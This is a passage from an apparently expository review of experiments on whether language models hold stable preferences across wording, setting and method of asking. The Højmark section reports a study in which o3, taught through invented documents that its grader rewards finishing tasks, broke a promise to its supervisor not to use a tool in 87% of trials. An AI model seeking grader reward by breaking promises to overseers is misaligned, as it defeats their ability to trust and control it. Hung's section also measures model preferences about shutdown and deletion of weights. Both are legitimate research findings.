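GPT-4.1's overall accuracy showed no clear change, but its probability of answering correctly fell by almost 20 percentage points on the tenth of questions where the meaningless text did most harm. Chance alone would produce some drops, especially among questions selected for having the largest ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of these chance drops by resampling the model's answers without the extra text, and subtracted the estimates from the figures in the last two columns.

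Different models changed their answers on different questions, and the average correlation between models on this benchmark was zero. This suggests that a few badly written questions weren't responsible, since those should have affected every model. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its answer would change, but not whether the answer would improve. Even ten tokens of meaningless text affected the answers.

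These questions have correct answers, so the figures don't measure how often irrelevant text reverses a preference. But they show a gap in the evidence for stable preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues placed software engineering material before their questions, they checked whether the fitted utilities stayed the same. Each utility combines many comparisons, so individual choices could change in opposite directions and leave the utility almost unchanged. A tester would have to compare the choice rates for each pair with and without the extra text to rule this out.

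Reasoning before answering reduced the effect of wording. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, the average change per question fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in the worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4. Pairwise tests that allow only a single-letter reply prevent a model from writing out its reasoning, so they may find more wording effects than people would meet in ordinary use.

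## Experiments that change the circumstances

A model that writes short code reviews however the request is worded may still write long ones for a different reader. To find this out, a tester has to change the situation, not just the wording, and see whether the model's choices change too. Trhlik and colleagues did this with five models, collecting more than 1.2 million forced choices from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

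### The same question in five settings

In the neutral setting, the model received only a question, such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. In the other four settings, the prompt first told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or the script of a vlog (a video diary). A line after the options told it to write that text and state which country it preferred. The model could write up to 768 tokens before naming its choice.

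Trhlik and colleagues avoided giving the model a persona, because anyone would expect a model playing someone else to answer differently. The vlog comes close to a persona, though, since the model writes a first-person script for the user to deliver.

The first experiment covered 15 countries and six traits. Four traits are subjective (better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture). The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have outside measures. Every pair of countries appeared 20 times in each order, in every setting. For each trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the winners differed between each pair of settings, which makes 60 comparisons per model. They also reran the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with new wording (such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one) and at five lower temperatures.

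| What changed for Llama-3.3-70B | Significant comparisons | Share | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 22 of 60 | 37% | 3 |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% | 7.5 |

The effect of the setting is far too large to be chance. The temperature result is what we would expect by chance at the 5% significance level. The wording result is less clear, because 30 independent tests at that level would produce three or more false positives about 19% of the time.

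This test can miss real changes because it adds up the changes over all 105 pairs of countries, so one country's gain in one pair can cancel another country's loss in a different pair. A second test compared each country's rank between two conditions and corrected for the number of tests. Differences were significant in 35.6% of comparisons between settings and 8.9% of comparisons between wordings. Wording therefore affects Llama's choices, but much less than the setting does. Trhlik and colleagues tried only one alternative wording per setting, on one model, so other paraphrases could have a larger effect.

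The result held with the new wording, where 31 of the 60 comparisons between settings were significant. It also held when Llama had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and the number of significant comparisons rose to 41. With the original wording and written reasoning, 111 of 300 comparisons across all five models were significant, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude.

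### Changes that cannot be preferences

Writing a vlog might give a model a reason to favour a more colourful country, but it does not affect life expectancy in Kenya. A change in the answers about life expectancy therefore cannot reflect a context-conditional desire. Yet 31% of the comparisons on the two objective traits were significant, not far below the 40% on the subjective ones, so at least part of the effect must come from something other than preferences. When Llama-3.3-70B answered without reasoning, nine of its ten comparisons on life expectancy were significant.

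These counts are also a poor guide to how large the changes are. Six of Claude's ten comparisons on life expectancy were significant. But among the answers that stayed the same when the options swapped places, only one of the 105 pairs of countries, Saudi Arabia and the United States, had different winners in different settings. Their life expectancies are similar. Pairs with the same winner in every setting contribute nothing to the test, so this one near-tie must account for all six results. A tester who saw only the count could easily conclude that Claude's knowledge of life expectancy depends on what it is writing.

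### A stable ranking with unstable details

In a second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, from saving 100 bees to a nuclear war. The design followed that of Mazeika and colleagues, who had claimed that coherent values emerge in larger models. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting.

The rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.96. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. As with changes of wording, a high correlation can hide many local changes. If *d* is the number of places that an outcome moves, the rank correlation is

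ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (50 × (50² − 1))

A correlation of 0.96 corresponds to an average *d*² of about 17, which is a typical move of four places.

But the 60.8% figure makes the changes look more widespread than they are. Each outcome had ten chances to differ, one for each pair of settings, and only 21.9% of the comparisons were significant. Preferences changed most for outcomes involving animals and human lives, and least for world events.

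Some of the local changes affected Claude's rankings. In the school essay setting, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above averting one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog setting and for none in the other settings. A tester who had used only the bare question would have reported that Claude always puts the human life first.

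### How much of the exchange-rate shift is noise?

Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the exchange rate between two outcomes depends on the setting. They divided one outcome's utility by the other's in each of the five settings, ignoring minus signs, and divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median was 2.47, averaged over the five models. Individual models ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude.

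Trhlik and colleagues do not report how much an exchange rate varies when they estimate it repeatedly within one setting, so we cannot say how much of the 2.47 comes from the change of setting. Five estimates of the same quantity always differ a little, and this ratio compares the largest with the smallest. If an exchange rate never changed but each estimate had a random error of about 20%, the largest would typically be 1.6 times the smallest. With an error of 40%, it would be 2.5 times. Other researchers could measure the variation within a setting from the published data, by drawing five resampled data sets from that setting, fitting utilities to each and calculating the same ratio.

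Small utilities make the problem worse. The scale sets the utility of "no change" to zero, so an outcome barely better than no change has a utility close to zero. If that utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, every exchange rate that uses it as the denominator halves, although the model's choices have hardly changed. This probably explains some of the extreme values. For Mistral, one pair of outcomes in 20 shifted by a factor of more than 155.

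Where a model ranks "no change" can depend on the setting. Suppose two outcomes are worth 2 and 1 units more than no change, so the exchange rate between them is 2. If a Reddit post makes the model value no change one unit less, the outcomes are then worth 3 and 2 units more, and the rate falls to 1.5. The rate changes even though the model still values the first outcome one unit more than the second. Something like this may have happened with Mistral, which ranked "no change" much lower in the Reddit setting.

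Trhlik and colleagues partly address the problem of small utilities by dividing by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million, which gives average shifts of 1.92 and 2.09, respectively. This removes many of the tiny denominators, but it does not provide a baseline for noise or keep "no change" in the same position.

A further check suggests that noise matters. Qwen's median shift was 2.33 with written reasoning and 1.36 without it. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of the setting, but it could also just add noise. When the options swapped places in the country experiment, Llama-3.3-70B's choices agreed 81.6% of the time with reasoning and 87.7% without it. Qwen's exchange rate between money and a human life still shifted 1.79-fold in the median region without reasoning, so there may well be a real effect, but 2.47 is not a reliable measure of its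 size.

### Is a repeatable shift a change of preference?

Trhlik and colleagues describe the effects of context as "structured, not stochastic". Their main evidence is the gap between the average ranks of countries in the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. The gap is 7.5 if every northern country ranks above every southern one, and close to zero if neither group has an advantage. Llama-3.3-70B's gap on the subjective traits was 2.68 in the neutral setting and 0.67 in the vlog.

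All five models favoured the Global South more in the vlog than they did on average across the settings, and all five favoured the Global North more than average in the neutral setting. If each model's direction were a coin toss, all five would agree in a given setting one time in 16. If the settings were also independent, all five would agree in at least two of the five settings about 3% of the time.

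The repeat experiments with Llama-3.3-70B are stronger evidence. The vlog produced the smallest gap at every temperature and again with the new wording, where the gap was 1.00, compared with 2.41 in the neutral setting. Random variation would not keep producing this pattern, but an effect of wording could, so the pattern does not show that the models' preferences depend on the task. The five models' results are also not fully independent, because their training data overlaps.

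Trhlik and colleagues leave open another explanation. The model may choose what it thinks the user expects, while its own preferences (if it has any) stay the same. A ghostwriter might praise Brazil in a travel vlog and Switzerland in a school essay without changing their mind about either country. Or the model may have no view about what this user wants and simply continue the text as such texts usually go.

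Some of the results fit these explanations well. In the Reddit setting, Claude became relatively more favourable to a crash in the US housing market. It may have come to value a crash more, or it may only have been writing what a frustrated would-be buyer might post. The models also adapted their style, using five to ten times as many contractions in vlogs and Reddit posts as in neutral answers. But the setting still mattered when Llama had to answer immediately, so these results do not show that the written text caused the choice. A model could anticipate a vlog's conclusion without writing the vlog.

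Trhlik and colleagues point out that their claim about context-dependence holds whatever the cause. But the cause matters to someone who wants to know what the model prefers, rather than just predict what it will choose in a vlog.

A simple follow-up would be to tell the model that the user has no opinion and will be equally happy with either country. If the difference between settings disappeared, the model had probably been guessing what the user wanted. If it remained, the model might be following the customs of vlogs, or it might not believe the instruction. Researchers could help test the first explanation by asking a separate copy of the model to predict which country a typical vlogger would choose. If the predictions closely matched the model's choices, that would support this explanation, though the model could also share vloggers' preferences.

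### Which details matter?

An experiment can also keep the setting the same and change a detail of the situation. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles and then gave them specific cases. Asked the general question, GPT-4.1 answered that people prioritise looks over money when choosing a partner. Told it was Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, it chose the very attractive Flora, who earns $70,000, over Veronica, who is average-looking and earns $90,000. Told it was Kate, with the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the higher-earning man.

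Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to a gender stereotype. GPT-4.1 cited compatibility and financial stability to explain its choice for Kate and never mentioned gender, so its explanation does little to help a tester find what caused the change. It is also unclear whose preference changed. The general question was about what people prioritise, while the specific ones asked the model to choose as Peter and as Kate. A model that believes men and women tend to choose partners differently could give all three answers without changing any preference of its own, though that belief may still be a harmful stereotype.

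Other pairs of prompts changed different details. Whether a detail is relevant depends on what it does to the options.

| Detail that changes between the prompts | Does it bear on the choice? |
|---|---|
| To save five pedestrians, a car must hit one person or two | Yes, because it makes swerving worse |
| Swerving will certainly hit two people, or has a 50% chance of doing so | Yes, because it changes the expected harm |
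| Most other players have chosen a gamble over a sure $50 | Only if the chooser wants to fit in, because the prompt already states the odds |
| The below-average worker demanding an equal bonus is a colleague or "you" | Not to the question of what the worker's motive is, though people know more about their own motives |
| The person choosing a partner is Peter or Kate | Only through assumptions about what men and women want |
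| Of 300 patients, a treatment saves 100 or lets 200 die | No, because the outcome is the same |

The car example shows that a relevant detail can reverse a choice without changing the underlying preference. GPT-4.1 swerved when this meant hitting one person but not when it meant hitting two. Gu and colleagues describe this as a switch from a utilitarian principle, which compares the number of people harmed, to a rule against causing harm. A single preference can also explain both choices. Suppose a chooser considers hitting a bystander three times as bad as failing to save a pedestrian. The chooser will then hit one bystander to save five pedestrians, because 3 is less than 5, but will not hit two, because 6 is more than 5.

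GPT-4.1's own explanation was instead that swerving would harm two people who were not otherwise at risk. The same reason applies when there is only one person, so it cannot explain why the choice changed.

To measure such changes, Gu and colleagues compare how often a model chooses a principle in general with how often it chooses the matching option in specific cases:

D = |P(principle in specific cases) − P(principle in general)|

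Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions and ten paraphrases of each. In their worked example, a model supports a principle in 9 of the 11 versions of a question (0.82) and chooses accordingly in 5 of 10 specific cases (0.50), a difference of 0.32. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave too many neutral answers to the general questions.

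Like a pooled consistency score, this measure cannot show whether a model's preferences change according to a rule or at random. Gu and colleagues accept that sensitivity to context is not bad in itself and may be useful where adaptability matters.

### Changing what a model believes about its audience

A model's choices can change because its preferences change or because its beliefs do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to change the beliefs. They studied the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. A model that wants a high score from the grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will behave differently only when they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

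If the prompt simply told the model these claims, the model might not believe them, since they are false and often implausible. It might also recognise the prompt as a test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants to see. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that treat the claims as fact. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it, because the trained model could simply copy that behaviour.

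Teaching the model what one party wants is not enough, because the model may infer that other parties want the same thing. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law favoured a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership must favour that style too, and adopted it. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. A model that starts using a style after learning that the grader rewards it may likewise have inferred that users want it.

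Their solution was to train two copies of each model on opposite claims. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other learns the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the gap is

R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

A positive gap means that the choices follow the grader, and a negative gap means that they follow the users. A model that likes double quotation marks for their own sake will use them in both copies, and its gap will be near zero. (For most of their results, Højmark and colleagues use a version of this gap that still works when the rates are close to 0% or 100%.)

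Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leanings.

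They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
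|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behaviour is more predictable once we know what it believes about the grader, although it would look less stable if we measured only how consistently it keeps promises. A constant disposition to do what the grader rewards would produce this pattern, because the two copies believe different things about the grader. The gap between the copies is more informative than the rates themselves, which the documents may also affect in other ways. The early version broke its promise less often in both copies than it had before reading the documents, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

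Højmark and colleagues suggest that the method could measure other dispositions, and it could be adapted to the vlog. One copy of a model would read documents saying that vlog viewers like to see poorer countries come out ahead and that teachers who mark school essays prefer to see richer ones ahead. A second copy would read the reverse. Both copies would then compare countries in both settings.

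If the first copy favoured the Global South in the vlog and the second favoured the Global North, the choices would depend on beliefs about the audience. If both copies favoured the Global South equally, those beliefs would not explain the shift. An intermediate result would suggest that they explain part of it. Because both copies read praise for both groups of countries, the documents should not simply make one group seem better. The tester would also have to leave example vlogs out of the documents, or the model could learn what vlogs contain instead of what viewers want.

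The same design could test whether a model keeps code reviews short for the reader's sake. One copy would learn that programmers want short reviews and students want long tutorials, and the other would learn the opposite. If the second copy wrote long reviews, that would show the original model had kept its reviews short to serve the reader.

Finding no difference between the copies would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found that a model may recall a taught fact when asked about it directly but fail to use it during a task. Training on the documents could also change the model in unintended ways. Even if the model used the new beliefs and still wrote short reviews, the tester would have ruled out only one explanation, because a habit of writing short reviews would survive the change of beliefs as easily as a desire for brevity.

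## Experiments that change the method of asking

A tester can also keep the outcomes and circumstances the same and change only the method of asking, for instance by requesting a price instead of a choice. A model that prefers one outcome to another should show the same preference however the tester asks. Hung tested this in August 2026 with 15 outcomes that matter to AI welfare researchers, including shutdown, deletion of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), loss of memory between conversations, and repetitive work.

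### Fifteen outcomes, five methods

Hung asked eight models about every outcome with each of five methods, and repeated everything five times:

- **Forced choice:** pick one of two described states, as in Mazeika and colleagues' test.
- **Numbered ramp:** collect as many points as possible, although one option also brings the outcome in question, at an intensity given as a number. The score is the intensity at which the model stops taking the points.
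- **Verbal ramp:** the same task, with the intensity described in words.
- **Exchange rate:** say how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another.
- **Self-prediction:** predict a choice that the model is about to make.

The scores have different units, so Hung put them on a common scale before dividing up the variance.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes that all models and methods share | 17.9% |
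| Changes in the ranking between methods, the same for all models | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that hold for every method | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the method | 18.6% |
| Random variation | 31.1% |

The headline figure of 87.6% uses only the two rows about differences between models. Their variances are 0.028 and 0.196, and the second is 87.6% of their sum, far above the simulated baseline of 36.5%. The result doesn't depend on any single method or model, since leaving out one at a time gives between 78% and 93%.

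The generalisability coefficient is 0.051 for one method used once and 0.348 for the full design. Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 methods to reach 0.80.

These coefficients concern differences between models. Someone who only wants to know how a particular model ranks the outcomes can also count the part of the ranking that all the models share. With the same variances, the coefficient is then 0.21 for one method used once and 0.65 for the full design. A single method is still a poor guide, but five together measure a model's own ranking considerably more reliably than they measure how it differs from other models.

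The results also vary by outcome. Only human oversight reaches 0.80, with a coefficient of 0.894, so the methods largely agree about which models are more willing to accept it. This does not show that the models want oversight. Hung found no difference between models that held across methods on four outcomes: deletion of weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations. The models were not necessarily indifferent to these outcomes. Deletion of weights produced larger method-dependent differences between models than any other outcome.

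That matters because Anthropic, which develops Claude, promised in November 2025 to interview each model before retiring it. An interview is also a method of eliciting preferences, and Hung argues that anyone who reports a preference should name the method used to elicit it.

Hung had to drop three of the eight models because the analysis needs a score in every cell of the design. Hermes gave a usable answer to only 37% of the questions, and Llama also left gaps. Claude refused 18% of the questions, and every exchange rate it gave was exactly zero, which leaves nothing to rank. The results cover only GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, a small sample for estimating how models differ. Hung also used only one deployment context.

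Gemini's exchange rates were zero 96% of the time. Putting these rates on a common scale stretches the few nonzero ones until the rates vary as much as a real ranking would, which can exaggerate the disagreement between methods. That exaggeration cannot explain the whole result, because the share stays above 81% no matter which method Hung leaves out.

Some scores on the verbal ramp may also run backwards, which could explain why its rankings have a correlation of −0.29 with those from the forced choices. The source for this method described only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for pleasant ones. A complete reversal is unlikely, because the verbal and numbered ramps have a correlation of 0.86, and flipping all the verbal scores would make two nearly identical tasks give opposite rankings. An error that affected only the pleasant outcomes is harder to rule out.

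### Neither noise nor a conditional desire

The effect of the method persists when the same questions are repeated, so it isn't random variation. Hung's five methods amount to about three, because some resemble each other and give similar results. The correlation between forced choice and self-prediction is 0.99, while the correlation between forced choice and the numbered ramp is 0.01.

The effect isn't good evidence of a conditional desire either. A conditional desire would require the method of asking to change what the outcomes are worth to the model, and being asked for an exchange rate doesn't make shutdown any better or worse.

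The methods may also measure different things. On the ramps, the model is told to collect points, so an obedient model might keep collecting them whatever it prefers. The results also depend on the intensities the tester chooses. Suppose a model would rather do repetitive work than be shut down. If the shutdown ramp runs from a 1% to a 5% chance of shutdown, and the work ramp runs from one hour of repetitive work to a thousand, the model may give up its points earlier on the work ramp. The tester would conclude that it dislikes repetitive work more than shutdown. A forced choice between certain shutdown and an hour of repetitive work would give the opposite ranking, even though the model's preferences had not changed.

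### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Gambles make the comparison cleaner because the tester can state the same odds and prizes in both tasks. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30 are both worth $9 on average. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer gamble in such a pair but put a higher price on the riskier one. Many researchers concluded that people have no stable preference between the gambles and construct one when asked.

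A 2026 experiment looked for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. For each of 28 pairs, the models chose a gamble in one conversation and named a selling price for each gamble in two others, with ten repetitions of each task. If *c* is how often a model chooses the safer gamble and *v* is how often it prices the safer gamble higher, a randomly selected choice and pair of prices disagree with probability

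c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

| Reasoning setting | Chooses safer, prices riskier higher | Chooses riskier, prices safer higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% |
| Highest | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% |

A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the total of 48.4% is not informative by itself. But random answers would split evenly between the two columns, and these results lean heavily towards the pattern found in people. The models also rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better, so they were not just failing to compare gambles.

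O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that noise can produce lopsided mismatches between choices and prices even when the preference is stable. Suppose a model prefers the safer of two gambles and chooses it 95% of the time, but its pricing is noisier, so it prices the safer gamble higher only 60% of the time. It will then choose the safer gamble and price the riskier one higher in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of comparisons, and choose the riskier gamble and price the safer one higher in 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%.

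But if the noise is as likely to push an answer up as down, a stable preference has to put both rates on the same side of 50%. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove this for individual choosers. If a model chose the safer gamble 80% of the time but priced it higher only 35% of the time, noise of this kind could not explain its answers.

Researchers can rarely ask one person the same question often enough to use this test. When O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 experiments that reported only group averages, about 80% were compatible with stable preferences. They then used newer data that linked each person's choices and prices, and made stronger assumptions about the noise. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data, but people were more cautious in their choices than in their prices in only about half of the groups.

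Language models are easier to test because a tester can repeat a question hundreds of times. In the 2026 experiment, the choice and pricing rates differed by an average of 34 percentage points at the lowest reasoning setting and 27 at the highest. Both rates can fall on the same side of 50% and still differ by that much, so the averages do not rule out a stable preference with noisy prices. To rule that out, a tester would have to check each pair of gambles separately.

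Pairs in which a model consistently chooses the riskier gamble would be especially useful. If the preference is stable and the prices are just noisier than the choices, contradictions in these pairs should run in the opposite direction, with the model sometimes pricing the safer gamble higher. If the model usually gives the higher price to the gamble it doesn't choose, either in these pairs or in pairs where it chooses the safer gamble, the method of asking has changed the ranking.

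Even a reversal of that kind would be hard to interpret as a conditional desire. The odds and prizes are identical in both tasks, and asking for a price does not make $30 worth more. A common explanation in psychology is that people give more weight to the prizes when they answer in dollars and to the chance of winning when they choose. On this explanation, the question, like the chocolate that made William forget his manners, changes which feature has the most influence without giving a reason for the change.

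Chawla and colleagues' idea that a model has several rankings suggests another mechanism. The model could have one ranking that puts safety first and another that puts large prizes first, and the question could affect which one it uses. Each answer would then follow from a consistent ranking, but the model would still lack a reason to switch between them.

The model may want safety when it chooses and a large prize when it sells. A seller has a reason to ask for more than a gamble is worth, but that reason applies to both gambles. The model's choices and prices together can also cost it money. Suppose it chooses the safer gamble, but would buy or sell the safer one at $9 and the riskier one at $11. A trader could swap the model's riskier gamble for the safer one, buy the safer one for $9 and sell back the riskier one for $11. The model would end up with the gamble it started with and $2 less.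 Contradictions are also less common at the highest reasoning setting, which suggests that some of them are mistakes, although that setting may change more than how carefully a model thinks.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of asking on 5,144 situations, including everyday problems and dilemmas for AI systems. It tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. The models rated prepared responses one at a time, chose between two of them, with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers.

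Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. All 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher, and in ten of them the result passed every check, including consistency across the four collections of situations. Among those ten, the median configuration chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The order of the options also affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test for this.

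Chetvergov and colleagues then had each model choose between its own earlier answer and the prepared responses. They scored a comparison as +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the prepared response in both, and 0 if its choice depended on the order. The median score was 0.79. A model would get that score if, for example, its own answer won 85% of the comparisons, the prepared response won 6%, and the choice depended on the order in the rest. This is strong evidence that what models choose is consistent with what they write, but not necessarily that both reflect the same values. A model could prefer its own answer because it recognises the style or because the answer fits the situation more closely.

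To compare values directly, Chetvergov and colleagues used software to identify ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, in the responses. The rankings of these values had a median correlation of 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers. The lower figures may partly reflect the software, since the main scoring program found no value in almost half of the free answers and different programs often disagreed about individual texts. No configuration had enough scored text to meet the standard the researchers had set for these comparisons.

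One of their examples shows why the three methods could give different answers even without scoring problems. In a situation about divorce, GLM-4.7 was asked to rate how similar each response was to its "own thoughts", and it gave the highest rating to one about personal growth and finding support. When it was asked to choose between pairs of responses based on what it would do or endorse, a different response won all of its comparisons. When it was asked what should be done, it recommended seeing a divorce lawyer and making a plan. A person could sincerely value personal growth and still think the first step should be to call a lawyer.

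### When the method brings new circumstances

Sometimes a new method also changes the situation. Abels and colleagues estimated the preferences of three models from 15 tests, ten established and five new, with tasks such as dividing money or paying for an environmental benefit. They then estimated them again from three games that the models played with a partner. In the tests, the models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own. In all three games, they gave it almost none. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games.

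The games could detect generosity. When the prompt told a model to care only about the other player's money, the weight estimated from the games averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models therefore seem to have behaved more selfishly in the games when nobody told them what to value.

This could be a context-conditional desire. A partner in a game acts in their own interest, and someone who would share a gift equally may see no reason to give up winnings to a competitor. It could also be an effect of the method, if asking a model to divide money leads it to give the answer people usually consider fair.

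A tester could separate these explanations using the last round of a game. The prompt discloses the partner's strategy, so the tester can calculate what each player would receive from each available move. The tester could then offer the same amounts as a plain division of money, once with another player who had earned the money in a game and once with no mention of a game. If the model was selfish whenever there was an opponent, even in the plain division, the relationship between the players would be the more likely explanation. If it was selfish only when it had to make moves in a game, the method of asking would be more likely.

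### Letting a model answer "it depends"

Most of these methods require a definite answer, so a model can't indicate that its preference depends on missing details. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models two more options, "equal" and "depends". To measure stated preferences, they took every pair from a list of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and asked which should generally take priority. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supported certain values, and counted each choice as a win for the values the chosen action supported. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

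When both tests forced a choice, the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. When only the stated test offered the extra options, it rose to about 0.7, and many other models' correlations rose too. When both tests offered the extra options, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

The correlations changed so much because Mahajan and colleagues left "equal" and "depends" answers out of the rankings. Depending on the model, these made up between 48% and 100% of answers in the stated test. Excluding them may have removed arbitrary choices and left the comparisons where the model had a clear priority. In the revealed test, some models chose these options in nearly every dilemma. A model that did so 95% of the time would leave only 150 decisions for ranking 16 values. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 values is below −0.5 or above 0.5 about one time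 in 20, so a moderately negative correlation does not show that a model acts against its stated values.

Excluding "depends" answers can also hide a conditional preference. Suppose a model prioritizes truthfulness when a user asks about their own records and privacy when they ask about someone else's. The stated-preference test does not specify whose records are involved, and the model answers "depends" to four versions of the question and "truthfulness" to the fifth. If the tester discards the four "depends" answers, truthfulness wins the only remaining comparison. But if most dilemmas in the revealed-preference test involve other people's records, privacy will win most of them. The tester will then report a gap between the model's stated and revealed preferences, even though the model followed the same rule in both tests.

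Mahajan and colleagues recognise that "depends" can be a reasonable answer to a difficult moral question, but exclude it because a ranking requires definite answers. Their option also combined "it depends" with "I cannot decide", so choosing it does not distinguish a model with a precise rule from a model with no opinion.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias in language models, reports a smaller effect from adding a neutral option, which rarely changed the results by more than five percentage points. When models chose an answer, their preferences closely matched those from forced choices. But the study's neutral options were "skip" and "prefer not to answer", which are better suited to avoiding a sensitive question than to saying that the answer depends on a condition.

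### Asking "on what?"

If a model answers "depends", a tester could ask what it depends on. The reply should name a feature that can be changed, such as whose records the user wants. The tester can then write two versions of the case that differ only in that feature and ask for a forced choice on each version several times, using a new conversation each time. It would also help to change a feature the model did not name, to check that the model's choices do not change with every detail.

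| Reply to "On what?" | Later choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Names a feature | Change as the model said they would | A conditional preference |
| Names a feature | Do not change with it | A cautious answer, or a wrong account of its own choices |
| Names nothing | Change with a feature the tester tried | A condition that the model did not report |
| Names nothing | Divide about equally in every version | Indifference |

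Computer scientists have a compact way to record the answers. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, describe a network that shows which features each preference depends on, with everything else held equal. For the invented model, the entry would be

user's own records: truthfulness > privacy

someone else's records: privacy > truthfulness

If a forced choice leaves out whose records they are, it can only give some mixture of these two lines. The network does not show whether a condition is relevant. "It depends on whether the question uses bullet points" would fit the same format, so the tester still has to judge relevance.

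The follow-up question is also worth asking when a model gives a definite answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models recognize when they lack the information to compare two options. For example, if we know only that someone likes pizza best, then sushi, then burgers, then salad, we can't tell whether they would prefer pizza and salad to sushi and burgers. The models almost never answered "can't decide" in such cases, although they got every comparison right when the ranking provided enough information. They were much more likely to say they lacked information about a food that was missing from the ranking. These questions were about another person's preferences, but a model could make the same mistake about its own by giving a firm answer to a question that leaves out the detail its choice depends on.

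## Choices the model has to carry out or pay for

In most of the experiments so far, nothing happened after the model answered. GPT-4o never received the car it chose over $1,000. Economists who study people distrust hypothetical questions because answers can be careless or flattering when nothing depends on them. They often carry out the choice, for instance by paying out the gamble a person picked.

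Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, adapted this idea to 20 language models. Each model receives two tasks, names its choice on the first line of its reply and then does that task. The stake is the work itself instead of money. This makes the test stronger in one respect, because the choice determines which task gets done, and that is the behaviour that matters to a user.

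It is less clear that the consequence matters to the model. A person who chooses an hour of sorting gives up that hour, but a model has no obvious other use for its time. Some studies also stop the model before it does much work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt told models to choose one of two tasks and do it, but the researchers ended the reply just before the work began. The models had no warning, so the interruption could not affect their choices. Any difference between these choices and answers to a hypothetical question must come from the instruction to do the task.

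*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives the strongest reason for doubt. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from terminal illness, if the text won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking of outcomes. Other models then compared the texts without seeing the promise. Texts written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

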